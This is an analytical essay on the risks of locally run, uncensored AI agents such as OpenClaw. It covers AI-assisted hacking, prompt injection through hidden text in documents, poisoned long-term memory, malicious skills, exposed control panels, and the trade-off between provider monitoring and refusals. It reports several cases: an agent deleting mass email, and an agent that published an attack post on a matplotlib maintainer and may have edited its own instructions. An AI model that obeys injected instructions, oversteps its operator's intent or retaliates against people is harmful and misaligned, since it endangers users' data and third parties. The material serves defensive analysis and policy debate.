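Professionals ran the espionage campaign, so it doesn't show what a lone operator can do. It is still useful because Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work in the attacks. If the AI had done that share of all the labour, Amdahl's formula would cap the speed-up at between 5 and 10 times. The real gain was probably smaller, because people had already built the system that directed the model and chosen the targets, and they still made several decisions in each attack.

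The firewall attackers reached hundreds of networks by trying many weakly protected ones. An agent is well suited to this because it can repeat a simple job in many places. The AI let the attackers do a team's worth of routine work, but it didn't give them the expertise to get through better defences.

### Misuse that nobody sees

All four cases involved hosted models, whose providers can search their own records for misuse. Nobody has such records for models that people run themselves, so these cases don't show that criminals avoid local models.

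The distortion could be very large. For example, suppose criminals used hosted models in 1,000 crimes and local models in another 1,000. If investigators discovered the role of AI in 20% of the hosted cases and 1% of the local ones, the public would hear about 200 hosted cases and 10 local ones. Hosted models would then account for about 95% of known cases but only half of all cases. These detection rates are hypothetical, since nobody knows the real ones.

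CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* refers to the disclosure in September 2026 that somebody had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. Noticing such use depends heavily on the provider, and there would have been none if that person had run a model at home.

None of the few public cases involving open-weight models is a confirmed attack by one person using a local agent. In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team reported malware that used an Alibaba model to generate commands to run on infected computers. The model's weights were open, but the malware accessed it through an online service, and the team linked the attack to Russian military intelligence.

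A month later, the security company ESET announced what seemed to be the first ransomware (software that locks people's files for money) to use a locally run model. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, who had not used it on any victims. ESET found it because somebody had uploaded it to a service that checks files for viruses, where an agent that stays on the attacker's own computer would never have appeared.

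On 6 October 2026, over a month after GLM-5.3's release, Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to the blog of the web-hosting company Donweb. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, since a sudden wave of successful attacks would probably have been noticeable. It is weak evidence about individual cases, because investigators can often tell that somebody stole data without learning which model, if any, the thief used, and many attacks go undiscovered for more than a month.

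Abuse of altered image models is easier to see because the pictures circulate. A local agent that only helps plan a crime or writes ordinary-looking code may leave no distinctive trace in what the victim receives.

Criminals are at least interested. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* quotes a security consultant, Jason Baker, who saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how to use GLM-5.2. But he also said that much of the AI-made malware researchers had found wasn't very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to expand their operations with AI as much as they wanted. There may be few known cases involving local agents partly because the agents haven't yet been worth the effort for criminals.

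### Money, materials and the risk of arrest

An agent can't do the physical parts of a crime. It may be able to order equipment, but someone has to pay for it, receive it and use it, and a supplier may ask who the customer is. If planning takes 30% of a project's time and physical work takes the rest, even an agent that planned instantly would make the whole project only about 1.4 times as fast. This limit matters a lot for weapons that require a laboratory or a workshop, and much less for fraud or hacking.

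Money is a smaller obstacle for crimes that need only a computer. Almost anyone can afford a $20 attempt, and even the roughly $1,000 that each Firefox exploit cost with GLM-5.3 is less than a month's pay for a skilled programmer in many countries. But getting paid is still difficult, because an extortionist who attacks 17 organisations has to negotiate with them and turn the ransoms into spendable money without being identified.

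More attacks also mean more chances to make a mistake. If each attack carries an independent 2% risk that the police will identify the attacker, the risk is about 29% after 17 attacks and 87% after 100. An agent may leave more traces than a careful person would, since it takes many actions and its operator doesn't watch all of them. Using AI doesn't guarantee that an attacker will avoid arrest. In early 2025, police arrested three Japanese teenagers on suspicion of breaking into mobile-phone accounts. The police said the teenagers had used ChatGPT to help write their program.

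On the other hand, a criminal working alone has no teammates who might quarrel, boast or cooperate with the police, and no recruits who could be informers. An agent on their own machine won't report them, although its stored history could become evidence if the police seize the machine. For some people, this secrecy might be worth more than the extra output.

### Skill that is hard to write down

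Much practical skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing and find it hard to put into words. A cook can follow a recipe exactly and still not know when the dough feels right. If a dangerous task depends on this kind of skill, an agent's instructions may not be enough for a beginner.

Researchers can test this by randomly giving some beginners access to AI and limiting others to the internet. An early trial, which OpenAI published in January 2024, involved 50 biology experts and 50 students. Those who had GPT-4 as well as the internet answered questions about biological threats slightly more accurately, but the difference could have been due to chance.

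Newer models help much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that beginners with access to AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On some of the tests, the beginners with AI did better than experts without it.

The gain largely disappeared in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers gave 153 beginners harmless laboratory tasks over several weeks. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate benefit.

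The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. The result rules out a tenfold gain for beginners in 2025, but not a doubling.

The trial is also more than a year old, and its participants used chatbots rather than agents with long-term memory. A better model might identify a beginner's mistakes from a photograph. However, the participants were given a laboratory and equipment, which a criminal would have to find.

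Beginners probably gain more in hacking than in laboratory work because an agent can run its own code, read the error and try again. Anthropic's August 2025 report described someone in Britain who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to build its main parts without Claude. The laboratory trial gives little sign of AI replacing missing skills in this way. But Anthropic inferred the seller's ability from conversation records and had no comparison group.

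### Defenders have agents too

Tools that help attackers do more can also help defenders. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Defenders can usually inspect their own code and settings, which outsiders may not have access to. The capability gap also gives defenders a head start.

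After finding a flaw, however, defenders still have to fix it, test the fix and get it to every user, so Amdahl's formula limits them as well. The fix can even help an attacker. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Firefox exploits that GLM-5.3 produced with the help of fixes. Faster delivery of updates might have prevented these exploits, but a faster agent for finding flaws would not have.

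Layers of protection give defenders more time. The few crude Firefox exploits that Claude produced in an earlier test worked only because Anthropic had switched off some of the browser's protections. By October, GLM-5.3 could attack real Firefox releases.

The benefits are also uneven. A large software company can run a hundred agents on its code and employ people to act on what they find, while a dentist's office with an old server may have nobody who knows that an update exists. The firewall attackers of early 2026 didn't need to beat the best defenders, because hundreds of network owners had left their networks poorly protected.

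## How these agents go wrong without a malicious operator

People often use "risk" for three different things. An operator can misuse an agent, as in the break-ins and extortion described in the previous section. An outsider can hijack it. Or the agent can exceed its instructions without anyone intending harm, for example by deleting a folder that its operator only wanted tidied.

Accidents need a different remedy from deliberate misuse. An operator whose agent might leak the family's bank details has good reason to want safeguards and may only need to hear about them, while an operator planning a crime will switch off any that get in the way.

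Hijacking can also harm people other than the operator. Jin and colleagues distinguish threats to an agent from threats through it. Someone who takes over a household's agent could read the family's files, and could also use the agent to send everyone in the address book scam messages that appear to come from someone they know.

### Hidden instructions

The best-known way to hijack an agent is prompt injection. An attacker puts text in a web page, email or file, and the model treats it as instructions from the operator. This can happen because the model receives the operator's request, the standing instructions and the document it opened as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches models to treat these parts differently, and OpenClaw labels outside text as untrusted, but neither measure guarantees that the model will ignore a command in a document.

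Suppose one of the bills in the household's folder contains an instruction, too faint for a person to notice, to send out copies of all the other bills. The attack works only if the agent reads text from strangers, has access to private data, and can send data out. The household's agent meets all three conditions even though it has no access to the bank. The bills show names, addresses and account numbers, and the agent can send files over the internet by running a program from the command line. If the agent could only write answers for the parent to read, the same instruction might produce a strange answer, but the agent couldn't send the bills to anyone.

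OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* points out that an attacker doesn't need to be able to message the agent, because search results, attachments and pasted code can all carry instructions. It also reports a public contest from 2026 with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user.

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
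| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

Even the lowest rate is only somewhat reassuring, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 63%. Skilled people who adapt their attacks to a particular defence do much better than the contest average, with published success rates above 80%.

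All four models are hosted, so the contest didn't test a locally run agent. But OpenClaw warns that small and old models are much easier to steer, and advises against giving them tools or letting them read an untrusted inbox. The family chose a small model at home to keep their bills private from a provider, but that choice may have made the bills easier for a stranger to get.

Running a model at home creates another weakness. Special markers in a model's input show where each speaker's text begins. Some programs for running models locally can mistake an imitation marker in a document for a real one, so the document's text may appear to come from the operator. OpenClaw removes the common markers from outside text, and providers such as Anthropic do their own filtering.

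### Instructions that take effect later

An injected instruction normally stops working when the session ends, but an agent with persistent memory may save it and follow it in a later session. Suppose a forged letter in the family's folder gives new payment details for the water company, and the agent records them as fact. The parent deletes the letter the next day, but the agent's note remains. Two months later, a genuine water bill arrives and the agent lists it with the forged letter's account number.

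The delay makes this hard to notice. The second run involves a real bill and an ordinary request, so a parent who checks it carefully may still see nothing wrong. An approval step might not help either, because the parent would be expecting the payment. To find the cause, someone would have to trace the account number to a note, and the note to a letter that is no longer there.

OpenClaw's rule against moving untrusted material into long-term memory should block some of these attacks if the program has correctly recorded where the material came from. The operator can also read through the notes, and August 2026 guidance from Hong Kong's privacy commissioner recommends regular manual reviews of long-term memory (PCPD 2026). A review would catch an odd instruction more easily than a false account number, which looks like a real one.

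### Malicious skills and open control panels

An attacker can avoid prompt injection by persuading people to install a malicious skill. The agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so the operator has in effect let the attacker instruct it. According to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, the security company Koi Security discovered a coordinated campaign on 1 February 2026 on ClawHub, OpenClaw's official site for sharing skills. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes skills that imitated tools for trading cryptocurrency and managing social media. Their convincing instructions tricked people into downloading harmful software themselves.

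Attackers could also reach some installations directly. OpenClaw's gateway, the program that connects the agent to chat apps, has a control panel. Anyone who can open the panel may be able to read stored passwords and give the agent orders. Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks* reports that Censys found more than 21,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, and that many were leaking login details.

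| Problem | Who counted | When (2026) | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | Researchers cited by ThaiCERT | 27 January to 1 February | More than 230 |
| Malicious skills | Koi Security | Early March | More than 820 of 10,700 |
| Exposed installations | Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 |
| Exposed installations | SecurityScorecard | 9 February | More than 135,000 |
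| Exposed installations | SecurityScorecard | Early March | 40,214 |

Koi Security estimated in March that about 8% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious. Freshfields gives 12%, and the Dutch data protection authority put the share at about a fifth in February. These estimates come from different weeks, while the number of skills was growing fast, and the researchers may have used different definitions of malware. None of them measures how many people installed a malicious skill, which matters more than the share of skills that are malicious.

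The counts of exposed installations differ even more. SecurityScorecard's figure fell by 70% within a month, possibly because operators closed their panels or because the company changed its method. An exposed installation has not necessarily been broken into, but SecurityScorecard judged that 63% of those it found in March, about 25,000 machines, had security weaknesses.

### Serious flaws and their fixes

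Researchers also found mistakes in OpenClaw's own code. One flaw, made public in early February, let an attacker run commands on an operator's computer after a single click. Another, nicknamed ClawJacked, let a malicious website take control of an agent running on a visitor's machine. OpenClaw's developers fixed this second flaw on 26 February, according to HKPC, a Hong Kong organisation that advises businesses. Running an agent at home doesn't by itself protect it from attacks like ClawJacked, which reached the agent through the operator's own browser.

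INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62228* (2026), a July entry in a Spanish government database, describes another flaw in OpenClaw, which let someone with limited permissions bypass the approval system and carry out actions they had no right to approve. The entry rates the severity at 7.7 or 8.8 out of 10, depending on the version of the scale. Operators had to install version 2026.6.5 to get the fix.

OpenClaw's developers usually close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a technical barrier, such as a login or the sandbox. They treat a model's susceptibility to hidden instructions as a known condition of using the program. That is defensible, because they can't repair the model, but it means a list of recognised flaws leaves out much of the problem. An operator who installs every update is still vulnerable to prompt injection.

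### What version 2.0 changed

Before version 2.0, OpenClaw let the agent run commands on the operator's machine without asking first. Its developers called this an intentional choice for a program with one trusted user. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, which covers the new version released in August, the sandbox is still off and commands still run without prompts unless the operator changes the settings.

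OpenClaw 2.0 does more to keep strangers out. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reported that the installer now stops if a network installation would let others access OpenClaw without a login. On an ordinary computer, the gateway accepts connections only from that machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent.

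Security agencies recommend running agents in containers, which are closed-off environments. But OpenClaw's ready-made container images accept connections from other machines by default, according to its *Security*, so an operator who uses one to isolate the agent also has to set up a login. Even careful people could overlook this.

These changes mostly address open control panels. They do much less about prompt injection, because the hidden instruction is in a document that the operator wanted the agent to read. Once the model follows that instruction, the agent can carry it out with the same broad powers it had before the changes.

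### Deleted email

Agents can also cause damage when no outsider is involved. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* describes the most widely reported example, in which a Meta employee who worked on AI security could not stop OpenClaw from deleting a large number of emails. An ordinary user probably wouldn't do better.

An entry in the OECD's incident database, *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach*, also mentions data deleted from a hard drive. An AI system wrote the entry's summary from news articles, so it is more useful for finding those reports than as separate evidence. In April, Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026) reported a dozen potentially dangerous actions by such agents, including deleting an inbox and sharing personal information.

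These cases can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because OpenClaw claimed more than three million users by April and people who lose a few files rarely report it. But they do show that a small error can cause an accident. An agent might misread "clear out the old newsletters", or a summary of a long conversation might drop the instruction to ask before deleting anything.

### An attack on a volunteer

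In February 2026 an AI agent published a 1,100-word post attacking the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. The agent, using a GitHub account called MJ Rathbun, had proposed a minor improvement to matplotlib, and Shambaugh, who recognised the account as an AI agent, had turned it down. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* gives Shambaugh's account. Willison (2026), in a blog entry of the same title, notes that the agent answered the rejection with a link to its post.

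The operator later came forward anonymously and said the agent ran on OpenClaw as an experiment in contributing to scientific software. The operator said they had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand, and described supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words. When the agent asked about comments on its work, the operator usually wrote something like "you respond, dont ask me".

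Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was only pretending to be an AI. The main evidence is the agent's public activity on GitHub, which continued day and night for 59 hours, with the post appearing eight hours in. But this doesn't rule out one short message from the operator, and only the operator has the private logs.

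The agent's instruction file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down if it was right, but contained no jailbreak and no order to harm anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator claimed not to know when the line about standing down appeared. If that is true, the agent may have changed its own instructions over many sessions, which would be another way for persistent memory to go wrong.

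Shambaugh could reconstruct what the agent did almost hour by hour but couldn't tell from the records who ran it. The operator came forward voluntarily six days after the attack but gave no name. The agent had used several models from several providers, so no single company saw everything it did, and if it had used only a downloaded model, no provider would have seen any of it.

Such operators may still be traceable. GitHub would normally hold an email address and login records for the account, which a court might be able to obtain but a victim acting alone can't. The Shamblog calls for rules that would tie agents to the people responsible for them.

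### Official warnings

The Dutch data protection authority issued a formal warning about OpenClaw and similar agents on 12 February. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that the authority told people to keep them off any system holding confidential data, such as financial records or identity documents. It asked parents to check whether their children had installed one and told anyone who suspected a leak to change their passwords immediately. It also stressed that running an agent on one's own computer doesn't automatically make it secure.

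Other authorities followed.

| Date (2026) | Authority | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Dutch data protection authority | Keep agents away from confidential data |
| 10 March | CNCERT, China's cybersecurity emergency team | Close the control panel to the internet, isolate the agent, keep logs |
| 16 March | Hong Kong's privacy commissioner | Give the agent as little access as possible; let a person make important decisions |
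| 1 May | Cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the US | Use agents only for low-risk tasks |
| July | China's cybersecurity standards committee | Guidelines for installing and using agents |
| August | Hong Kong's privacy commissioner | A checklist from installation to removal |

CNCERT named four dangers: prompt injection, misunderstood commands, malicious skills and flaws in the program, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. It also criticized "inherently weak default security configurations", according to The Hacker News (2026). CNCERT told users to disable automatic updates but install security fixes promptly. These instructions can be compatible, since an automatic update could bring in code that nobody has checked, but following both is a lot of work for someone who installed an agent to save time. Thailand's cybersecurity team, ThaiCERT,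 passed the advisory on six days later in its *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026).

In March, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner advised people not to give an agent administrator rights and to use only the latest official version (PCPD, 2026). The city's government also told its departments not to install OpenClaw, according to The Star's *Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw* (2026).

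CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the five-country guidance on adopting agentic AI in May. PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it as saying that organisations should never give an agent unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes a passage that puts "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. By contrast, the head of Britain's data protection authority called agentic AI a future concern after the Dutch warning, according to MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner*.

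These warnings are mostly about security and privacy, such as what an agent can reach and who might take control of it, and much less about whether its model refuses harmful requests. The August checklist from Hong Kong comes closer to addressing refusals, because it includes choosing a suitable model and adding safeguards around it. All this advice is for people who want to avoid harm, so it does nothing about an operator who wants to cause it. It also applies just as much to an agent running on Claude as to one running on an uncensored model at home.

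### Whether uncensored models are easier to hijack

Removing a model's refusals might also make it easier to hijack. Neither the contest results nor OpenClaw's advice shows whether it does, because the contest used hosted models with their training intact and the advice distinguishes models by age and strength. The effect may depend on what the attacker asks the model to do.

If a hidden instruction tells the household's agent to send out the family's passwords, a model with intact refusals might decline because the request is plainly harmful, even if it mistakes the attacker for the operator. An uncensored copy would lack that backup safeguard. But many attacks can use requests that sound harmless, such as forwarding a file or changing a date, and refusal training does little against those. To resist them, the model has to notice that the instruction came from a document. Developers can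 train that ability separately, and removing refusals might leave it intact.

Caution about destructive actions is different from refusing forbidden requests. An operator is allowed to delete email, so an agent that asks before emptying an inbox is checking what the operator wants. Altering a model to comply more readily could weaken this habit too, but it won't necessarily do so.

A fairly simple direct test would be to run an open-weight model and its uncensored copy in the same harness, give both the same documents with hidden instructions and the same ambiguous requests to delete files, and count the failures. Using the same original model matters because other differences between models can have a large effect. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the contest, resisted attacks far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so training can matter more than size.

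Operators also have reason to be careful because the typical uncensored model is small, and small models are easier to steer whether or not anyone has altered them. An agent called MJ Rathbun did harm even though its operator apparently didn't use an uncensored model.

### What protection costs

The usual defences are isolation, least privilege (giving the agent only the access its job requires) and approval by a person. Each makes an agent less useful, though how much depends on the job.

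OpenClaw's standard sandbox has no internet connection and can't change system files. The family would lose very little by using it, since the bills and the spreadsheet are on the computer and the sandbox only needs access to one folder. An agent that books flights couldn't work there unless its operator allowed some connections, and every permitted website is a possible source of hidden instructions.

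Least privilege can also take away a little of an agent's usefulness or a lot of it. OpenClaw publishes a hardened configuration that blocks file access, commands and scheduled jobs, and leaves the agent little more than messaging. With those settings, the household's agent couldn't open the folder. But OpenClaw advises operators to start from the hardened settings and restore individual tools as needed, so the family can restore access to that one folder and still give the agent no access to the bank. Dania Durnas of Aikido Security, whom The Shamblog quotes, argues that anyone who makes OpenClaw safe has "rebuilt ChatGPT with extra steps". That overstates the case, because operators can keep the tools they need and leave the rest blocked.

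A second agent without tools can also read untrusted documents and pass a summary to the main one. This limits what a hidden instruction can do directly, but it requires an extra run for every document. The summary may also leave out a detail such as a due date, and it could repeat a false account number from the document.

If an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and the operator spends 15 seconds checking each one, approvals take 50 minutes a day. People who face that many requests will probably start approving them unread, or tell the agent to stop asking, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. If the agent needed approval for only four important actions a day, checking them would take one minute. Hong Kong's August guidance suggests requiring approval for sending personal data to others, deleting it permanently and changing system settings. But a job running overnight would then have to wait until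 morning whenever it reached one of these steps.

Backups are a less disruptive protection against deletion, because the agent can keep working and the operator can undo its mistakes. But they can't undo a leak or a published post. Isolation also protects against only some harms. MJ Rathbun ran on a sandboxed machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data safe. This didn't protect Shambaugh, because the operator had set the agent up to publish posts on the open internet.

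## The argument for worry, premise by premise

The worry about locally run, uncensored agents combines several claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject others. In order, they make this argument:

1. Capable models are public, because anyone can download their weights.
2. The safeguards trained into those weights do not last.
3. Nobody can monitor, ban, patch or recall a copy that runs on someone else's machine.
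4. Tools and memory turn a model's advice into action.
5. This makes some people who mean harm more effective.
6. Defenders can't adapt in time.
7. The added harm outweighs the benefits.

If all seven premises are true, governments have a strong reason to restrict the release of the weights of capable models. But most of the premises are matters of degree, so doubt about one usually reduces the worry without removing it.

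AISI accepts the early premises, writing that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released". Neither concludes that the harm of open weights outweighs the good, and AISI describes the task as balancing the two. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call each new release "another uncontrolled experiment on the public" unless safeguards improve a lot, but they want conditions on releases, not an end to them. People who want precautions and people who want a ban therefore disagree about the last premise.

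The evidence on four of the premises is fairly clear. Capable weights are public, although the best of them trail the hosted models by roughly two to seven months and need expensive hardware. Their safeguards don't last, since modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. Tools let a model act on a computer as well as give advice, but there is little evidence that memory adds much. Agents seem to make some criminals more effective at attacking weakly protected computers. However, nobody has publicly confirmed an attack by one person using a local agent, and beginners in a laboratory showed no clear gain.

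### What nobody can take back

A developer who delays publishing a model's weights can still release them later, but can't correct or withdraw them once they are published. This matters even when a release looks safe. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being seriously dangerous, and the danger would take three months to discover. If the model is hosted, the developer can then withdraw it, so the harm lasts three months. If people have downloaded copies that stay useful for two years, the expected harm is eight times as large, even though the chance that the model is dangerous is the same.

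A released model can also become more capable after its developer has finished testing it. GLM-5.3's score on the exploit test rose more than tenfold when Japan's AI Safety Institute changed the harness settings. Someone modifying the model can go further and train it on new material. Tests before release therefore give only a provisional estimate of what the model will be able to do, and the developer cannot undo the release if that estimate proves too low.

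How long the danger lasts depends on the subject. People gradually fix or replace the software that a 2026 model can attack, so a copy of that model should find fewer targets in 2028. Knowledge about dangerous pathogens doesn't go out of date in the same way, because human bodies can't be patched like software. Irreversibility is therefore a bigger problem for biology than for hacking, even though the evidence that AI helps attackers is much stronger for hacking.

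Some proposals for making AI safer assume that a company stands between the model and its users. The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the defences recommended in an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fail for open models because people with bad intentions have the weights from the start.

### What providers can see

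When a model runs locally, no AI company can stop a crime in progress or learn from it afterwards. If criminals move to local models, researchers lose much of the evidence they need to judge how dangerous those models are. Casper and colleagues warn that scattered use makes it hard to study the risks of open-weight models, weigh harms against benefits and decide where best to intervene.

Restricting hosted models can have the same effect. A US government order took hosted Anthropic models offline for about 18 days, reportedly after a trusted partner found a jailbreak that could turn them into unrestricted hacking tools. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that the capability still existed and the order only stopped people in the US from monitoring its use. That is partly a guess about where users went, but some could have switched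 to a downloaded model the same day.

A common reply is that people misuse hosted models too, as in all four of the best-known cases of criminals and spies using agents. Epoch AI's tests on Firefox also support this reply. In these tests, Ament and colleagues called the work a security exercise but otherwise acted as a real attacker would, and no provider of GLM-5.3, including Z.ai itself, stopped them.

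This reply shows that monitoring is unreliable, but not that it is useless. If a provider had only a 5% chance of noticing a misuser in any given week, it would still catch about 64% of those who kept going for 20 weeks. A person running a local model never faces that risk, however long the project takes. Persistent memory makes long projects easier, so losing even a weak monitor matters more.

Another reply is that an agent's operator still has to deal with the outside world. Take an extortion attempt against a company:

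| Stage | Who might notice, with a hosted agent | Who might notice, with a local agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and planning | The provider | Probably nobody |
| Breaking in | The provider, the target, network companies | The target, network companies |
| Sending the threat | The provider, the victim, the messaging service | The victim, the messaging service |
| Collecting the money | Banks and currency exchanges | Banks and currency exchanges |
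| After an arrest | Investigators, from the computer and the provider's records | Investigators, from the computer, unless the operator wiped it |

Using a local agent removes the early warning but leaves most of the later traces in place. That may be tolerable in the extortion case, because the company has a chance to spot the break-in before it loses anything important. It is much worse for a crime like a bombing, where the victims may notice nothing until the explosion. To prevent it, the police might have to rely on a suspicious purchase or a tip from someone who knows the attacker.

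### Refusals without monitoring, and monitoring without refusals

Refusals and monitoring protect against different things, though people often discuss them together. Suppose someone wants to extort money from a small medical practice and can choose between two versions of the same agent, with the same tools and memory. One runs on their own computer and still has its refusal training. The other never refuses, but a provider hosts it and monitors everything it does.

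For this crime, monitoring protects better than refusal. The private agent will probably refuse a plainly criminal request, but the user can keep rewording it without anyone finding out, and the model may not refuse at all if the user presents the job as a security test. The monitored agent starts work immediately, but its provider receives the practice's name, the stolen files and the draft ransom note, and needs to recognise only one of these to close the account and call the police.

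The result changes if the person only wants to know what dose of a common medicine would kill someone. The monitored agent answers within seconds, so closing the account a day later comes too late. An automatic filter could block the answer in time, but that would have the same effect as a refusal. A refusal might at least stop somebody acting on impulse.

So refusals matter most when a single answer could do the damage. Agents often work in many steps, where monitoring matters more, so the lack of monitoring is probably a larger problem for them than the lack of refusals, even though "uncensored" is the more alarming word.

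Most of the good reasons to run an agent privately are not reasons to remove its refusals. A journalist sorting a source's documents needs privacy, but may never ask for anything that a model would refuse. A novelist who wants a convincing murderer may need a model that doesn't refuse, but might not mind if a provider could read the draft.

Unfortunately, a developer can't give the journalist a private agent without also giving the extortionist the means to make one with neither protection.

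### How much time defenders have

In July, AISI put the capability gap at four to seven months, which it describes as time for defenders to prepare. CAISI reached a similar result that month, judging GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

AISI cautioned that its estimate didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two hosted models that had made unusually large advances in April. In under five months, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, although Barry's broader comparison put it six to seven months behind the best hosted models.

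Even people who favour open weights have treated this delay as a safety measure. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Nathan Lambert's newsletter *Interconnects* in the week of Anthropic's announcement, called a delay of 6 to 18 months "a total blessing". It also argued that few attackers could afford to run a model on the scale of Mythos, which it guessed would take around 100 processors, at about $10,000 a day.

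Both points have weakened since April. Estimates of the lag in hacking ability are now near or below the low end of the range that Interconnects found reassuring. GLM-5.3 fits on six newer processors, and renting them at $3 an hour each would cost about $430 a day. The model doesn't match Mythos Preview in every respect, but that may not matter to an attacker who mainly needs exploits.

The head start also isn't available to everyone. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so a small software company outside that group had to wait for a comparable model it could use. Interconnects also objected to this arrangement, saying that relying on one private company to secure the world's essential systems was "not a tenable equilibrium".

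Those who do have access must complete several steps before an equivalent open-weight model comes out. Suppose they take 60 days to find a flaw with a new model, 30 to write and test a fix, and 7 to release it, and that a typical customer takes another 32 to install it. The total is 129 days. If the open-weight model comes out seven months after the new one, that leaves about 12 weeks to spare. If it comes out after four months, the typical customer is still unprotected for about a week, and the slower half of customers for longer.

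### How quickly people repair their systems

Web browsers are close to the best case, because they normally update themselves. Firefox and Chrome both ship updates every week. Epoch AI's attacks on the latest versions of Firefox depended partly on an unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it in the 27 October release.

Other systems take much longer to repair. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully repaired only about 54% of the known flaws it examined in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of company networks over the year. The median repair took 32 days. These figures predate the latest models, but they suggest that a longer capability gap would do little to protect a large share of networks, because their owners weren't repairing known flaws in the time they already had.

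In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Nearly two months later, the WannaCry ransomware spread through that flaw to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. Organisations that had installed the fix were safe from that method of attack.

After a capable model becomes public, defenders also have much less time to get each fix to users. Attackers can study a published fix to learn about the flaw during the patch gap, the time before users receive the update. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to produce each Firefox exploit, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. If a fix becomes public at a random point in a weekly update cycle, an attacker that fast would have a working exploit for about two to three days on average before the update came out.

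Developers can shorten that period without waiting for better AI. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and getting them to users faster. Their attacks on Chrome failed despite around $100,000 spent on computing. They warn that the failure is weak evidence of safety, because a stronger open-weight model or better instructions might have succeeded.

Events since GLM-5.3's release don't clearly favour either side. In early October Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos Preview had become public in April. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". By 30 October Lambert was less sure that "fine" was the right word, and expected an expensive period of turbulence in the software industry. Lambert also cited a Wall Street Journal report that cyberattack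 responders were under strain, and took this as a sign that the system was working.

That is a generous reading, but the number of disclosures isn't enough to settle the matter. Defenders can fix a flaw once it is disclosed, so a sudden rise in disclosures may mean that defenders are catching up, that attackers have more flaws to exploit, or both. More useful measures would be how many machines still lack a fix after a week or a month, and how many break-ins used flaws that already had a fix.

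Governments already seem to be planning for attackers who have these models. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the US) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the agencies no longer believe anyone can limit powerful hacking abilities to benign users. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from upgrading weak systems.

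The claim that defenders can't adapt in time is therefore too general. Browser developers probably can, if they shorten the patch gap. The owner of a forgotten firewall won't be ready even after four years, unless someone else replaces the firewall or forces the update.

### Harm compared with what?

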